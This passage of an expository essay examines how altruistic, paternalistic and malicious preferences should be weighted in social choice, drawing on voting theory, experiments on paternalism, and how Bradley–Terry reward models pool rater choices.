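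It also gives little guidance when a preference concerns several people. A wish that the majority applicant win the scholarship is also a wish that the minority applicant lose it. Both applicants can claim a say, and they will give opposite answers. The dogs are affected by the decision about their shelter, but they cannot accept or refuse anyone's concern for them.

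## If goodwill is kept, how much should it count?

Suppose officials have separated Ben's goodwill towards Ana from Dora's disapproval and Ed's malice, and decided to keep the goodwill. They still have to choose how much weight to give it. Giving it no weight would exclude it, but if they count it in full, people with many friends gain an advantage over people with few, as Sarah did.

### How much care each person receives

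A blog post called *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* sets out a simple model. Each person j has a welfare, x_j, which measures how well her own life goes. Each person i also has a utility, u_i, which is what she tries to increase:

u_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j,

where Σ_j means adding over every person j. The weight w_ij is how much i cares about j, and everyone gives her own welfare a weight of 1. A completely selfish person gives everyone else 0, and a complete altruist gives everyone 1. The post imagines a mother who gives ½ to her partner and to each of her children, and 1/10,000 to everyone else, which is just enough for her to sacrifice herself to save ten thousand strangers. The model has no negative weights, so it leaves out people like Ed.

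If officials add up everyone's utility, the weight on j's welfare is the sum of w_ij over everyone who cares about her, including herself. Suppose Ben and Carl each care about Ana half as much as about themselves, and there is no other goodwill among the three.

| | Weight on Ana's welfare | Weight on Ben's welfare | Weight on Carl's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
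| Carl | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose officials can provide either a benefit worth 1 to Ana or one worth 1.5 to Carl. The weighted totals are 2 × 1 = 2 for Ana and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 for Carl, so Ana gets hers, even though Carl would have gained more. Carl loses out partly because of his own affection for Ana. If he cared only about himself, her weight would be 1.5 and the two benefits would tie.

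### Goodwill that changes nothing

Goodwill has no effect on the result if everyone has the same amount of it for everyone else. If each person in a community of five gives their own welfare a weight of 1 and each other person's welfare a weight of 0.2, everyone's welfare gets a total weight of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Multiplying everyone's welfare by 1.8 does not change which option ranks first.

However, the amounts have to be equal. Suppose Ed stops caring about the other four. Each of them now receives care from only three people, so their totals fall to 1.6 each. Ed's stays at 1.8, so the only selfish person in the community now counts the most. Impartial goodwill doesn't favour anyone's friends, but it adds weight to everyone except the person who has it, so the most generous people end up with the least weight.

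As with the stray dogs, excluding goodwill matters when officials don't otherwise count the people or animals it is directed at. In one of the post's examples, a rich country has 10 million citizens, and 10 million poor people live outside it. Moving $100 from a rich person to a poor one lowers the rich person's welfare by 1 unit and raises the poor person's by 100. Suppose a citizen gives every other person a weight of one in a hundred million. She won't donate $100 on her own, because she values the poor person's gain at only a millionth of a unit. But she will support a law that makes every citizen donate, because she values the gains of 10 million poor people at about 10 units and her own loss at 1. The law is a pure loss if officials count only citizens' welfare, but its benefits far outweigh its harms if they also count this weak goodwill.

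### Correcting the weights

Ng's remedy was to leave pure concern for others out of the sum whenever those others are already counted in it. The economist John Quiggin (blogging as John Q, 2003) drew the same conclusion about non-paternalistic altruism in *Other-regarding preferences* by considering families. In a household of M people who care about each other as much as about themselves, each person's welfare counts M times. For example, if a park is worth 10 to each of four such relatives, each reports a value of 40, and the family's total is 160. If a different park is worth 30 to each of four people who live alone, their total is 120. Officials who compared these totals would build the family's park, although it does a third as much good.

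Quiggin pointed out that voting doesn't have this problem. Four relatives who agree have four votes between them, however much they care about each other.

One reader replied that the fault was in the counting, not the preferences. Officials could give each person a fixed amount of care to divide among herself and others. *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014) does this by making each person's weights add up to 1. In Quiggin's family, each relative would then give a quarter to each of the four, including herself, so everyone would receive a total weight of 1 and the park would be worth 40 again.

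This doesn't help Carl. Under the same rule, he and Ben each keep two-thirds of their weight and give a third to Ana, so Ana's total is 5/3 and Carl's is 2/3. Her benefit now outweighs his by about 1.67 to 1, a wider margin than before. Everyone has the same amount of weight to give, but some people still receive more than others, and those who care about others now lose part of their own weight.

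Officials could instead equalise what people receive by dividing each person's weight by the total care she gets. But then everyone's weight is 1, which has the same effect as ignoring goodwill towards anyone who already counts.

One compromise is to cap each person's weight. With a cap of 1.4, Carl gets his benefit, by 1.5 to 1.4, but with a cap of 1.6, Ana gets hers. A cap stops extreme popularity from dominating the sum, but any particular number is hard to justify, and popularity still matters below it.

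| Rule | Ana's benefit of 1 counts as | Carl's benefit of 1.5 counts as | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all goodwill in full | 2 | 1.5 | Ana |
| Make each person's weights add up to 1 | 1.67 | 1 | Ana |
| Cap weights at 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Carl |
| Count goodwill only for those with no voice | 1 | 1.5 | Carl |

The last rule fits Ng's argument best. It would keep the citizens' concern for stray dogs and drop Ben's concern for Ana. However, it doesn't give the dogs a sensible weight. Five people who each care about the dogs with strength 3 contribute 15 to the sum. If the town grew to 5,000 people with the same feelings, they would contribute 15,000, even though the dogs would be no colder than before. Counting the dogs' own interests in the sum would avoid this.

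Ignoring goodwill can also mean overruling everyone, as it did with the dogs' shelter. In another of the post's examples, two parents consider buying their child an expensive toy. The toy adds 10 to the child's welfare, and paying for it takes 9 from each parent's. The parents care about the child as much as about themselves but not about each other, so each parent's utility rises by 10 − 9 = 1. All three want the toy, but total welfare falls by 8. As with Ng's two policies, the purchase is a mistake if the aim is to increase welfare, but not if the aim is to satisfy preferences. Officials can usually avoid choosing between these aims by letting the parents spend their own money, but they have to choose if the family asks for a subsidy.

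### Paying for someone else's safety

Public agencies face this problem when they estimate what people would pay for safer roads. Bergstrom and Jones-Lee concluded that agencies should leave out non-paternalistic altruism but can count altruism that is concerned only with other people's safety. This is because a non-paternalistic altruist cares about what other people pay as well as what they get.

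Suppose a crash barrier outside Ana's house costs 120, and she would pay up to 100 for the extra safety. Going by her preferences alone, the agency shouldn't build it. It then asks Ben what Ana's safety is worth to him. He cares about her half as much as about himself, so he says 50. The agency adds this to her 100 and, since 150 is more than the cost, builds the barrier and bills Ana. She is now worse off by 20, which Ben counts as a loss of 10 to himself. The agency counted his concern for her safety but not his concern for her money. If it counts both, the total is −20 − 10 = −30, so it still shouldn't build the barrier.

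Ben could offer to pay part of the cost, but he would have no reason to. If he pays an amount t, Ana pays 120 − t, so she gains t − 20. Ben loses t and values her gain at half its size, which leaves him with

−t + 0.5(t − 20) = −0.5t − 10.

This is negative whatever he pays. He would do better to give Ana the money to spend on something she wants more than the barrier.

Now suppose Carl would pay up to 30 to make Ana safer and doesn't care how much money she has left. If he pays 25 toward the barrier and she pays 95, each of them gains 5. His concern for her safety is a reason to build the barrier, because what she pays doesn't offset it.

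The cancellation is exact for Ben because Ana both uses the barrier and pays for it. If a stranger paid, Ben would favour the barrier out of goodwill, but only as a way of transferring something from the stranger to Ana, and he would usually prefer a cash transfer.

So this kind of cost-benefit analysis keeps Carl's concern and drops Ben's, whereas a filter on meddling would do the opposite. It would also count Dora's objection to the novel, since she might pay to stop Ana from reading it and doesn't care what Ana loses. The two methods differ because the agency is looking for a deal that benefits everyone, while the filter is meant to stop other people from overruling Ana. Counting Carl's 30 does Ana no harm if he actually pays his share. But if the agency merely adds his 30 to her 100, finds that the total exceeds the cost of 120, and charges her the full cost, she has to buy safety that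 she thinks is too expensive. Agencies that count paternalistic concern should therefore make sure that the paternalists pay their share.

### Public spirit at the ballot box

These objections to counting goodwill depend on officials knowing how strong each person's preferences are. In an election, officials know only which options each voter prefers, so goodwill can supply information the ballots would otherwise lack.

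*Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives the example of 100 voters split evenly between two options. Each supporter of *a* gets 1 unit of welfare from it and nothing from *b*. Each supporter of *b* gets 100 units from it and nothing from *a*. If officials break the tie in favour of *a*, society gets a hundredth of the welfare it could have had, and the ballots don't show this. The ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare the winner provides is called distortion. If voters consider only themselves, no rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance can put a limit on distortion.

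Flanigan and her co-authors suppose instead that each voter judges an option by

(1 − γ) × her own welfare + γ × the average welfare of all voters,

where γ, her level of public spirit, is between 0 and 1. In the example, a supporter of a values a at 1 − 0.5γ and b at 50γ, so she switches to b once γ is above about 0.02. A concern for others that makes up only 2 per cent of her judgement is enough to correct the result.

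If everyone has the same γ, adding up these judgements gives the same totals as adding up welfare. Equal and impartial goodwill therefore makes no difference when officials can add up strengths of preference, but it can make a lot of difference when they can only count votes.

The proof uses the fact that someone who cares about the average, but still votes for an option with lower total welfare, must gain a good deal from that option herself. The more such voters an option needs in order to win, the more welfare it has to provide. Under Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, distortion can be no higher than

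(2(1 − γ) / γ + 1)²,

where γ is now the lowest level of public spirit among the voters. If that level is 0.5, the limit is 9, however many options there are. If it is 0.1, the limit is 361, which is not very reassuring, though it describes the worst case and not a typical election. Under ordinary plurality voting the limit rises with the number of options, and under a rule that picks the option with the fewest last places there is still no limit at all. Flanigan and colleagues also show that Copeland's rule keeps some limit even if a minority of voters, up to almost half, have no public spirit.

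More public spirit can still make a particular election worse. Suppose five voters rank three options under the Borda rule, which gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place.

| Option | Welfare for each of three voters | Welfare for each of the other two | Total welfare | Points if all are selfish | Points if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
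| b | 0 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| c | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 2 |

If the voters are selfish, the best option, a, wins. When they become public-spirited, the first three notice that b does more good than c and move it into second place, and the extra points make b the winner. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, every voting rule sometimes fails in this way, unless it lets one voter decide everything or can choose an option that everyone ranks below some other one.

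Their results are about impartial goodwill. They distinguish public spirit from altruism towards particular groups, and leave voters who want to do harm for later work. They also ask why officials who know which option is best for everyone don't just choose it. Part of their answer is that, in a democracy, voters should decide how much weight the common good gets. They suggest encouraging public spirit through citizens' assemblies and similar discussions, and cite studies in which these increased it.

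Even complete public spirit cannot make up for a ballot that collects too little information. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025) studies votes on how to spend a public budget. Suppose a town could build either one library or nine playgrounds for the same money. Every voter may rank the library first because it is the best single project, but the ballots don't show whether it is better than nine playgrounds together. If each playground is nearly as good as the library, choosing the library provides only about a ninth of the possible welfare. The paper proves that when voters rank single projects and the rule doesn't use chance, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of projects. Having voters rank whole bundles of projects reduces it. Even with no more bundles than there are projects, the worst-case distortion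 grows only with the square root of the number of projects.

### Asking people whom they care about

Salehi-Abari and Boutilier instead ask people to report what they want for themselves and how much they care about each of their neighbours in a social network. A program combines the two, so nobody has to find out what her neighbours want. Separate reports would also let officials apply any of the corrections above, which they can't do if each person gives them a single number.

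In the local version of the model, people care about what their neighbours want for themselves. In the global version, they care about how satisfied their neighbours are overall, which depends on those neighbours' own neighbours. The paper illustrates the difference with four voters and three options. Two voters put a first, the third puts b first and the fourth puts c first.

| | Weight of the first voter | Second | Third | Fourth | Winner by first choices |
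|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a |
| Local | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | b |
| Global | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 2.36 | c |

In the global version, the fourth voter counts for more than the other three together, because affection passes along the network and accumulates on him. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier treat this as the correct result, but Dworkin would have seen the same problem in it as in Sarah's case.

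The global version can also fail to give an answer. If two people care only about each other's satisfaction, nothing determines how satisfied either of them is. A reader who replied to Quiggin gave the everyday example of a group at a conference who can't agree on a place for lunch until somebody admits to wanting something. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier avoid the problem by assuming that everyone cares at least a little about what they want for themselves.

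They tested the model on simulated networks of 1,000 people who gave a quarter of their weight to themselves and the rest to their neighbours. With five options and random preferences, ignoring empathy changed the choice in 58 per cent of cases in the local version and 51 per cent in the global one. The average losses were about 28 and 22 per cent, on a scale where the best option loses nothing and the worst loses 100 per cent. With real rankings from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 Irish election, the winner often changed, but the average losses were only 1 to 3 per cent. The networks in that test were simulated, so the test doesn't show how much Dublin voters cared about each other.

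These losses are also measured by the empathetic total, which is the right measure only if popular people should count for more. If the total without empathy is correct instead, officials in the same experiment who use the local version lose about 28 per cent on average, and those who use the global version lose about 23 per cent. The simulations show that the choice of total matters, but they cannot show which total is right.

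*Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Larson, 2019) develops the idea for group recommendations. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) applies it to panels of experts and infers the weights instead of asking for them. In the later paper, an expert has empathy for a colleague if the colleague's preferences influence her own. Weighting experts this way may make good use of their expertise, since an expert whom colleagues trust should perhaps count for more, but it has little to do with goodwill.

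### Extra weight for people who would lose most

Officials can also depart from equal weights without making anyone's weight depend on her popularity. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study AI systems whose decisions affect many people. One of their methods maximises total welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a chosen floor. They prove that this is the same as maximising a weighted total in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight, whether or not they are popular. They also describe a public-spirited version, which limits how much a person may lose in proportion to what society gains. The designers set this limit, and it doesn't depend on how people feel about each other.

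They tested the floors on the judgements of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. When they maximised total welfare without floors, some people ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. They ran similar tests on judgements about who should get a kidney and whom a driverless car should spare. In these tests, what they call a participant's welfare is largely the satisfaction of her views about what should happen to other people, so external preferences are included in the total before anyone decides how much weight to give them.

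Wojtowicz and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that training a model on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same effect on people's welfare as answering each request by following a randomly chosen rater. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, their choices don't show how strong their preferences are, just as votes don't in an election. Public-spirited raters might restore some of that information, because a rater who cares only a little about an answer could defer to people who care a lot. Developers who removed all concern for others from the comparisons would lose this benefit.

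## Do people's real preferences fall on one side or the other?

We invented Ben, Carl, Dora and Ed with a single motive each. Real people may have both Ben's motive and Carl's, or may respect one neighbour's wishes and ignore another's. Economists have studied this by giving people some control over what a stranger receives, telling them something about what the stranger wants, and watching what they do.

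### Money or nicotine patches

Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, let people donate to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price. Suppose a pack costs 10 and is worth 6 to him. A donor could buy him the pack or give him the 10 in cash, which he could spend on whatever he likes best. A donor like Ben should therefore give cash.

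When one group could give money and another could give patches, average donations were 40 per cent larger in the patches group. When people could give both, more than 90 per cent of donations were patches. The results held in three further experiments, which changed the framing, replaced the money with food stamps, or replaced the patches with exercise.

These donors cared more about the patient's health than about how much he valued the gift, so they resemble Carl. But a filter that classed them all as meddlers would probably be too strict. The patient did put some value on the patches, and a smoker can want to quit but be unwilling to pay the full price, as Harsanyi's Jack might be. A donor who gave him patches may have been supporting that wish. Giving patches also leaves the patient free to keep smoking, so it doesn't show that the donor would overrule him.

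### Taking options away

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) tested whether people would remove a stranger's options. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants (the deciders) drew up menus for people who would take part later (the choosers). One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €2 on the day and €9 in six months; or €4 on the day and €2 in six months. Deciders could remove one or two of them. They gained nothing by doing so, and if they only disapproved of an option, they could advise against it or write the chooser a message.

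Across four such menus, deciders removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. About 38 per cent of deciders never removed anything. When deciders removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser in 65 per cent of cases and worse in about a quarter. So most restrictions were paternalistic in the usual sense, though a sizeable minority are hard to explain as attempts to help.

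Some deciders might have restricted the menu just because they enjoyed being in charge. To check, Ambuehl and colleagues replaced the later payment with an experimental currency whose value in euros only the chooser knew, which left deciders no reason to disapprove of the chooser's priorities. Deciders restricted the menu and called this helpful in 26 per cent of rounds in the original task and 11.7 per cent with the new currency.

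Another part of the experiment resembles the wants probe. Deciders drew up a menu for each of four kinds of chooser, who were either patient or impatient, and either happy with this or inclined to regret it. On average, they let impatient choosers with regrets take €0.31 less on the day than impatient choosers who were happy. So, unlike Dora, they took some account of what the other person wanted. But they also restricted the happy ones. The reported averages imply that a happy, impatient chooser could take at most about €3.45 on the day, from a menu that originally went up to €5.

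The deciders' own tastes explain part of the rest. Among those who ever restricted anyone, the most patient set a limit about €1 lower than the least patient did. Deciders also assumed other people were like themselves. The least patient expected a free chooser to take €1.30 more on the day than the most patient did. As a result, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many choosers their limits would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. Telling deciders what people actually chose did not reduce this bias.

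This is a problem for any filter that relies on asking people whether they are following someone else's wishes. A patient decider could honestly answer yes because she believes that most people want what she wants. Officials would have to compare her beliefs with what the choosers say, because her sincerity is weak evidence that she is following their wishes.

### Free to make a mistake

In Cologne the deciders had to guess what the chooser would want, but participants in *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) knew. The study recruited 8,004 people to resemble the general population of the United States and matched each with a stranger who was about to choose between a safe $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Participants knew that the stranger was going to gamble because he had the odds wrong, and that he would take the $4 if he understood them.

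Some participants could give the stranger the $4 and take the choice away. Only 33.5 per cent did so when he had miscalculated, and 30 per cent when someone had given him false information. Other participants could tell him the correct odds and let him choose, and about 86 per cent did. Both interventions would leave him with the $4, so the difference comes from how people felt about making the choice for him.

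The rates were similar in a second study with 6,033 new participants, at 35.4 per cent for imposing the $4 and 82.5 per cent for correcting the odds. A third group could not let the stranger decide and had to pick an option for him, and 69.8 per cent of that group gave him the safe payment. Bartling and colleagues compared the three groups to estimate how many people hold each combination of views.

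| Estimated share | Option they think better for the stranger | Would correct the odds | Would impose the $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.4% | Safe | Yes | Yes |
| 34.4% | Safe | Yes | No |
| 12.7% | Risky | Yes | No |
| 17.5% | Risky | No | No |

If Carl is typical of the people in the first two rows, there is about an even chance that he would warn Ana about the novel but leave the decision to her. A survey question about only whether he wanted her to avoid the book would not show this, and officials who recorded his answer as −3 would be treating advice as a vote for a ban.

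The last two rows are harder to interpret because the same answer could come from ignoring the stranger's wishes or from following them too literally. These people thought the gamble was better for him, although they knew he would reject it if he understood it. Some may have relied on their own preference for gambling, since participants who liked taking risks were less likely to choose the safe payment for him. Others may have thought they should respect the choice he was actually about to make, even if it was mistaken.

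Each participant made one decision, so the shares come from comparing groups, and nobody can say which row a particular participant belongs in. Officials can use the experiment to estimate roughly how many people would overrule a stranger, but not to identify those people, as an input filter requires.

*Paternalistic Interventions*, by Bartling and Srinivasan, also finds that people prefer informing to restricting. In its large US sample, this held both for people who might intervene and for people who might be on the receiving end. Both groups were more willing to see an intervention when they thought the person likely to make mistakes. People on the receiving end wanted interventions more if they had a right to withhold consent, which fits Cederborg's idea of giving each person a say over what others want for her. *Far from free* (Brütt and Ernst, 2025) reports that Grossmann's experiments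 found that people are less paternalistic when more information is available.

However, people judge their own competence and other people's by different standards. Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* describes a study in which participants chose between paternalistic and other versions of six policies. On average, they picked the paternalistic version 28 per cent of the time for themselves, 38 per cent for another employee and 65 per cent for a child. Participants also thought they were more capable than the average employee. Most people cannot be more capable than a typical colleague, so some of the protection they would impose on other employees must be based on a mistake.

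### Food boxes and gift cards

Restrictions on welfare benefits are a more realistic test, because taxpayers do decide what poorer people may buy. Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025), in *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, asked 1,997 members of the US public to make decisions about a food stamp recipient. The recipient would get either a box of food every month for six months or gift cards, which he could spend on almost anything except groceries, including alcohol, tobacco and lottery tickets. A box cost $55 to $75. Participants knew there was a 1 in 20 chance that their recipient was real.

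In one set of decisions, participants either imposed the food or let the recipient choose between food and gift cards worth a stated amount. About 8 per cent always let him choose, and another 12 per cent imposed the food only when the gift cards were worth nothing. About 13 per cent imposed the food even when he could have had $130 in gift cards, roughly twice what the box cost. Hostility doesn't explain this, because only 3.9 per cent cancelled deliveries when they later had a chance to cancel some of them.

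In another set of decisions, participants themselves had to choose food or gift cards for the recipient, and their choices responded strongly to his wishes. They first named, in effect, the gift card value at which they would switch from food to cards. They then learned whether the recipient valued the food at more or less than $70 in cards. Their switching point rose by about $19 on average if he valued it at more, and fell by about $14 if he valued it at less.

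Someone who cares this much about what the recipient wants, but isn't sure what that is, has a good reason to let him choose. Yet 40 per cent of participants switched at the same point whether they were choosing for him or deciding whether he could choose, so something was cancelling out the advantage of letting him decide. Ambuehl and colleagues concluded that many people dislike giving recipients control, enough to sacrifice up to about a tenth of the aid's value to avoid it. They fitted a model to the decisions to estimate how often people would impose the food when the cards were worth about as much as the box, if one motive disappeared.

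| Motives in the model | Estimated share who impose food |
|---|---|
| All motives | 52.1% |
| No feelings about giving or denying the recipient control | 28.7% |
| No concern for the recipient's welfare | 44.8% |
| No fixed views about the proper form of aid | 43.9% |

These people do not fit neatly into the categories we have used so far. Imagine a neighbour who would be glad for Ana to read the novel if she wants to, as long as he is the one who gives permission. If officials ask which outcome he favours, his answer follows Ana's wishes, and he passes the wants probe as easily as Ben. If they ask whether Ana should decide, he sounds more like Dora. A filter based only on outcomes would keep his preference and would not detect his objection to her having the choice. In the Cologne experiment, by contrast, few people seemed to want control for its own sake. The deciders and choosers there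 came from the same pool, whereas here one group was paying for the other, at least through taxes.

Participants also overestimated by more than 50 per cent how much recipients valued the food, so they overruled more people than they intended. According to the model, correct beliefs would reduce the share who impose food from 52.1 to 29.2 per cent. Actually correcting people may have less effect. In an experiment by Hickman in Kenya, which Ambuehl and colleagues cite, very poor people overestimated how much their peers would spend on alcohol and cigarettes, but correcting them made little difference to the restrictions they were willing to impose.

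Participants' decisions also depended on what they thought they were preventing. They imposed food more readily after reading information that drew attention to recipients' drinking. But they imposed an especially healthy box about as often as one that matched what recipients usually eat, even though they thought only the healthy one would improve recipients' diets. If they had mainly wanted to benefit the recipient, as Carl wants to benefit Ana, they should have imposed the healthy box more often. They seem to have cared more about stopping purchases they disapproved of.

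### People like us

Brütt and Ernst found that how people respond to others' wishes depends on whose wishes they are, as well as on who is responding. In April 2025 they gave a version of the Cologne task to 600 people representative of the US population. Each participant first picked the four characteristics most important to their identity from a list that included religion, gender and political affiliation. They then drew up menus for two choosers, one from the 10 per cent most similar to them on those characteristics and one from the 10 per cent least similar.

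Participants removed about 24 per cent of the options, with no detectable difference between choosers who were similar to them and choosers who were not. But the restrictions were about twice as closely tied to what participants thought the chooser wanted when the chooser was similar. For dissimilar choosers, the restrictions were also tied to participants' own patience, a link that more or less vanished for similar ones. When the chooser was dissimilar, participants were also nearly 5 percentage points less likely to say that their restrictions helped.

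Brütt and Ernst had not planned the analysis that separates the two influences, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures. If the analysis is right, the same woman could be like Ben towards a neighbour from her own church and more like Dora towards a neighbour from a different one. Officials who tested her with the first neighbour would wrongly trust her preferences about the second. They would have to run the wants probe for each pair of people, or at least each pair of groups, which is far more work than classifying each person once.

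Not everyone behaved this way. About a fifth of participants placed almost no restrictions on anyone, and non-religious people and political independents were more common among them than among the rest. Another fifth or so restricted others a great deal, especially choosers unlike themselves, and Christians and Republicans were more common in this group. A filter that removed restrictive preferences would therefore remove more from some religious and political groups than from others. That may be fair, since people who meddle more have more to remove, but the groups that lost more would have good reason to ask who had designed the filter.

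### From the laboratory to the law

Choices as small as whether to remove a €4 payment predict political views to some extent. In Cologne, participants who imposed more patience on choosers also more strongly supported taxing alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks in Switzerland, where they would not have to pay the taxes, and restricting expensive short-term loans in Germany. Lighter drinkers were more in favour of the alcohol tax, just as patient people imposed more patience on choosers. In the American study with the gamble, people who refused to impose the safe payment were more likely to doubt that governments can improve lives by restricting choice. Participants' decisions about food boxes were very closely related to their opinions on food stamps.

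However, the experiments produced different results about who intervenes. Republicans and other Americans behaved almost identically in the study with the gamble. Everyone in that experiment knew what the intervention would achieve, so Bartling and colleagues suggested that the parties may disagree more about what paternalistic policies achieve than about whether to respect people's freedom. But in the experiment with food boxes, conservatives imposed the boxes much more often than liberals did. In the model, this difference came from conservatives' stronger dislike of giving recipients control and their more fixed views about aid. Concern for the recipients' welfare was about the same on both sides.

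The likely explanation is that people have much stronger political feelings about a person on food stamps than about an anonymous gambler. There was suggestive evidence that participants, mostly conservatives, restricted black recipients more than white ones. A filter tested on abstract choices could therefore look reliable and then fail on the subjects where meddling does the most damage. The food box results also don't show that half of all Americans would interfere with a stranger's reading.

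### Does Dora see a victim?

None of these experiments involved an objection quite like Dora's. The people who imposed food regardless of what the gift cards were worth come closest. Baron has reported more direct evidence that people would impose some of their values on others even against the others' interests. Such people differ from Carl, who would stop if he learned that he was making Ana worse off.

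But when psychologists ask people to suppose that an act harms nobody, they may not believe it. In 2012 DeScioli, Gilbert and Kurzban reported that people who condemn supposedly victimless acts tend to name a victim anyway. The researchers took this to mean that people condemn the act first and then find a victim. On that view, Dora decides that reading the novel is wrong and only afterwards says that it will corrupt Ana or damage the community.

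Gray, Schein and Ward argued in 2014 that people see a victim automatically, rather than adding one as an afterthought. They proposed that the mind represents wrongdoing as one person hurting another, so anyone who sees a wrong also sees someone suffering from it. In their five studies, people associated apparently harmless wrongs with victims and suffering. People did so even when they had to answer quickly, which is hard to explain if they were working out a justification.

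Both sides expect Dora to mention a victim, so her doing so will not help officials tell her from Carl. She may also be sincere, particularly if Gray and his colleagues are right. The facts probe still separates the two in principle, but if Dora truly sees a victim and someone persuades her that there isn't one, her objection might shrink along with Carl's. If she can't be persuaded, officials will not know whether she would object to a harmless book or has never been able to imagine one.

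## Can a reward model see the difference in people's choices?

The economists who ran these experiments could change what participants knew about a stranger and see how the participants' decisions changed. Developers who train reward models usually have only a request, two answers, and a record of which answer a rater preferred. Whether that is enough to distinguish Carl, Dora and Ed depends on how developers turn choices into scores.

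### From choices to scores

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score and assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between scores:

P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, the scores the reward model gives the two answers to the same request. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. The probability is 0.73 if answer 1 scores 1 point higher and 0.95 if answer 1 scores 3 points higher. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

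To fit the reward model, a program gives each recorded choice a penalty of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower. The program then adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, the total is smallest when answer 1 scores ln(80/20), or about 1.39, points higher, because the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is then 0.8.

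Real choices may not fit any set of scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the example of Rock–Paper–Scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so circles like the one in Sen's story don't appear in the scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, in general, fitting finds the scores whose predictions come closest to people's choices, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often.

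### Carl, Dora and Ed choose the same answer

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to help her get the novel. Answer 1 tells her which library has a copy, and answer 2 politely declines. All five members of the community then choose the answer they prefer.

| Person | Preference about Ana's reading the novel | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | 1 |
| Ben | +1 | 1 |
| Carl | −3 | 2 |
| Dora | −3 | 2 |
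| Ed | −1 | 2 |

Two out of five choose answer 1, so the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(2/3), or about −0.41. Answer 2 gets the higher score, and training on these scores would push the assistant towards declining.

If we replaced Dora and Ed with two more people like Carl, or Carl and Dora with two more people like Ed, the labels would stay the same, so any method that uses only the labels must produce the same scores. A larger reward model or a million more raters answering the same question would not help. Economists call this a problem of identification, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

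Asking the same people again might reveal how strong their preferences are. If we treat the numbers in the table as differences in reward, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that Carl and Dora would each choose answer 1 about 5 per cent of the time and Ed about 27 per cent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found some evidence that stronger preferences are more consistent when ten people repeated their judgements after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9 per cent of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6 per cent if they had called it slightly better. But repeating the question can't distinguish disapproval from malice. A neighbour who mildly disapproved of the novel, with a strength of 1, would be exactly as inconsistent as Ed.

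### What pooling does

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but the reward model does not receive as input. The paper's examples include who the rater is and which standard developers told her to apply. People's motives also fit the definition.

They proved that when a developer pools such choices, the fitted scores rank answers by a version of the Borda rule. An answer's rank depends on the average probability that a rater would prefer it to a random alternative. They illustrated the danger with an imaginary college admissions chatbot. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students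 miss information they need to afford college.

Suppose 80 per cent of students each lose 1 unit of welfare by reading about the grant and 20 per cent each gain 20. Mentioning it adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per student on average. But if all students choose the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant scores 1.39 points lower. The richer students' preferences are entirely personal, since they concern only what those students read themselves. But because the developer gives everyone the same chatbot, those preferences affect poorer students just as Dora's disapproval affects Ana. A filter that removed every external preference would not fix this problem.

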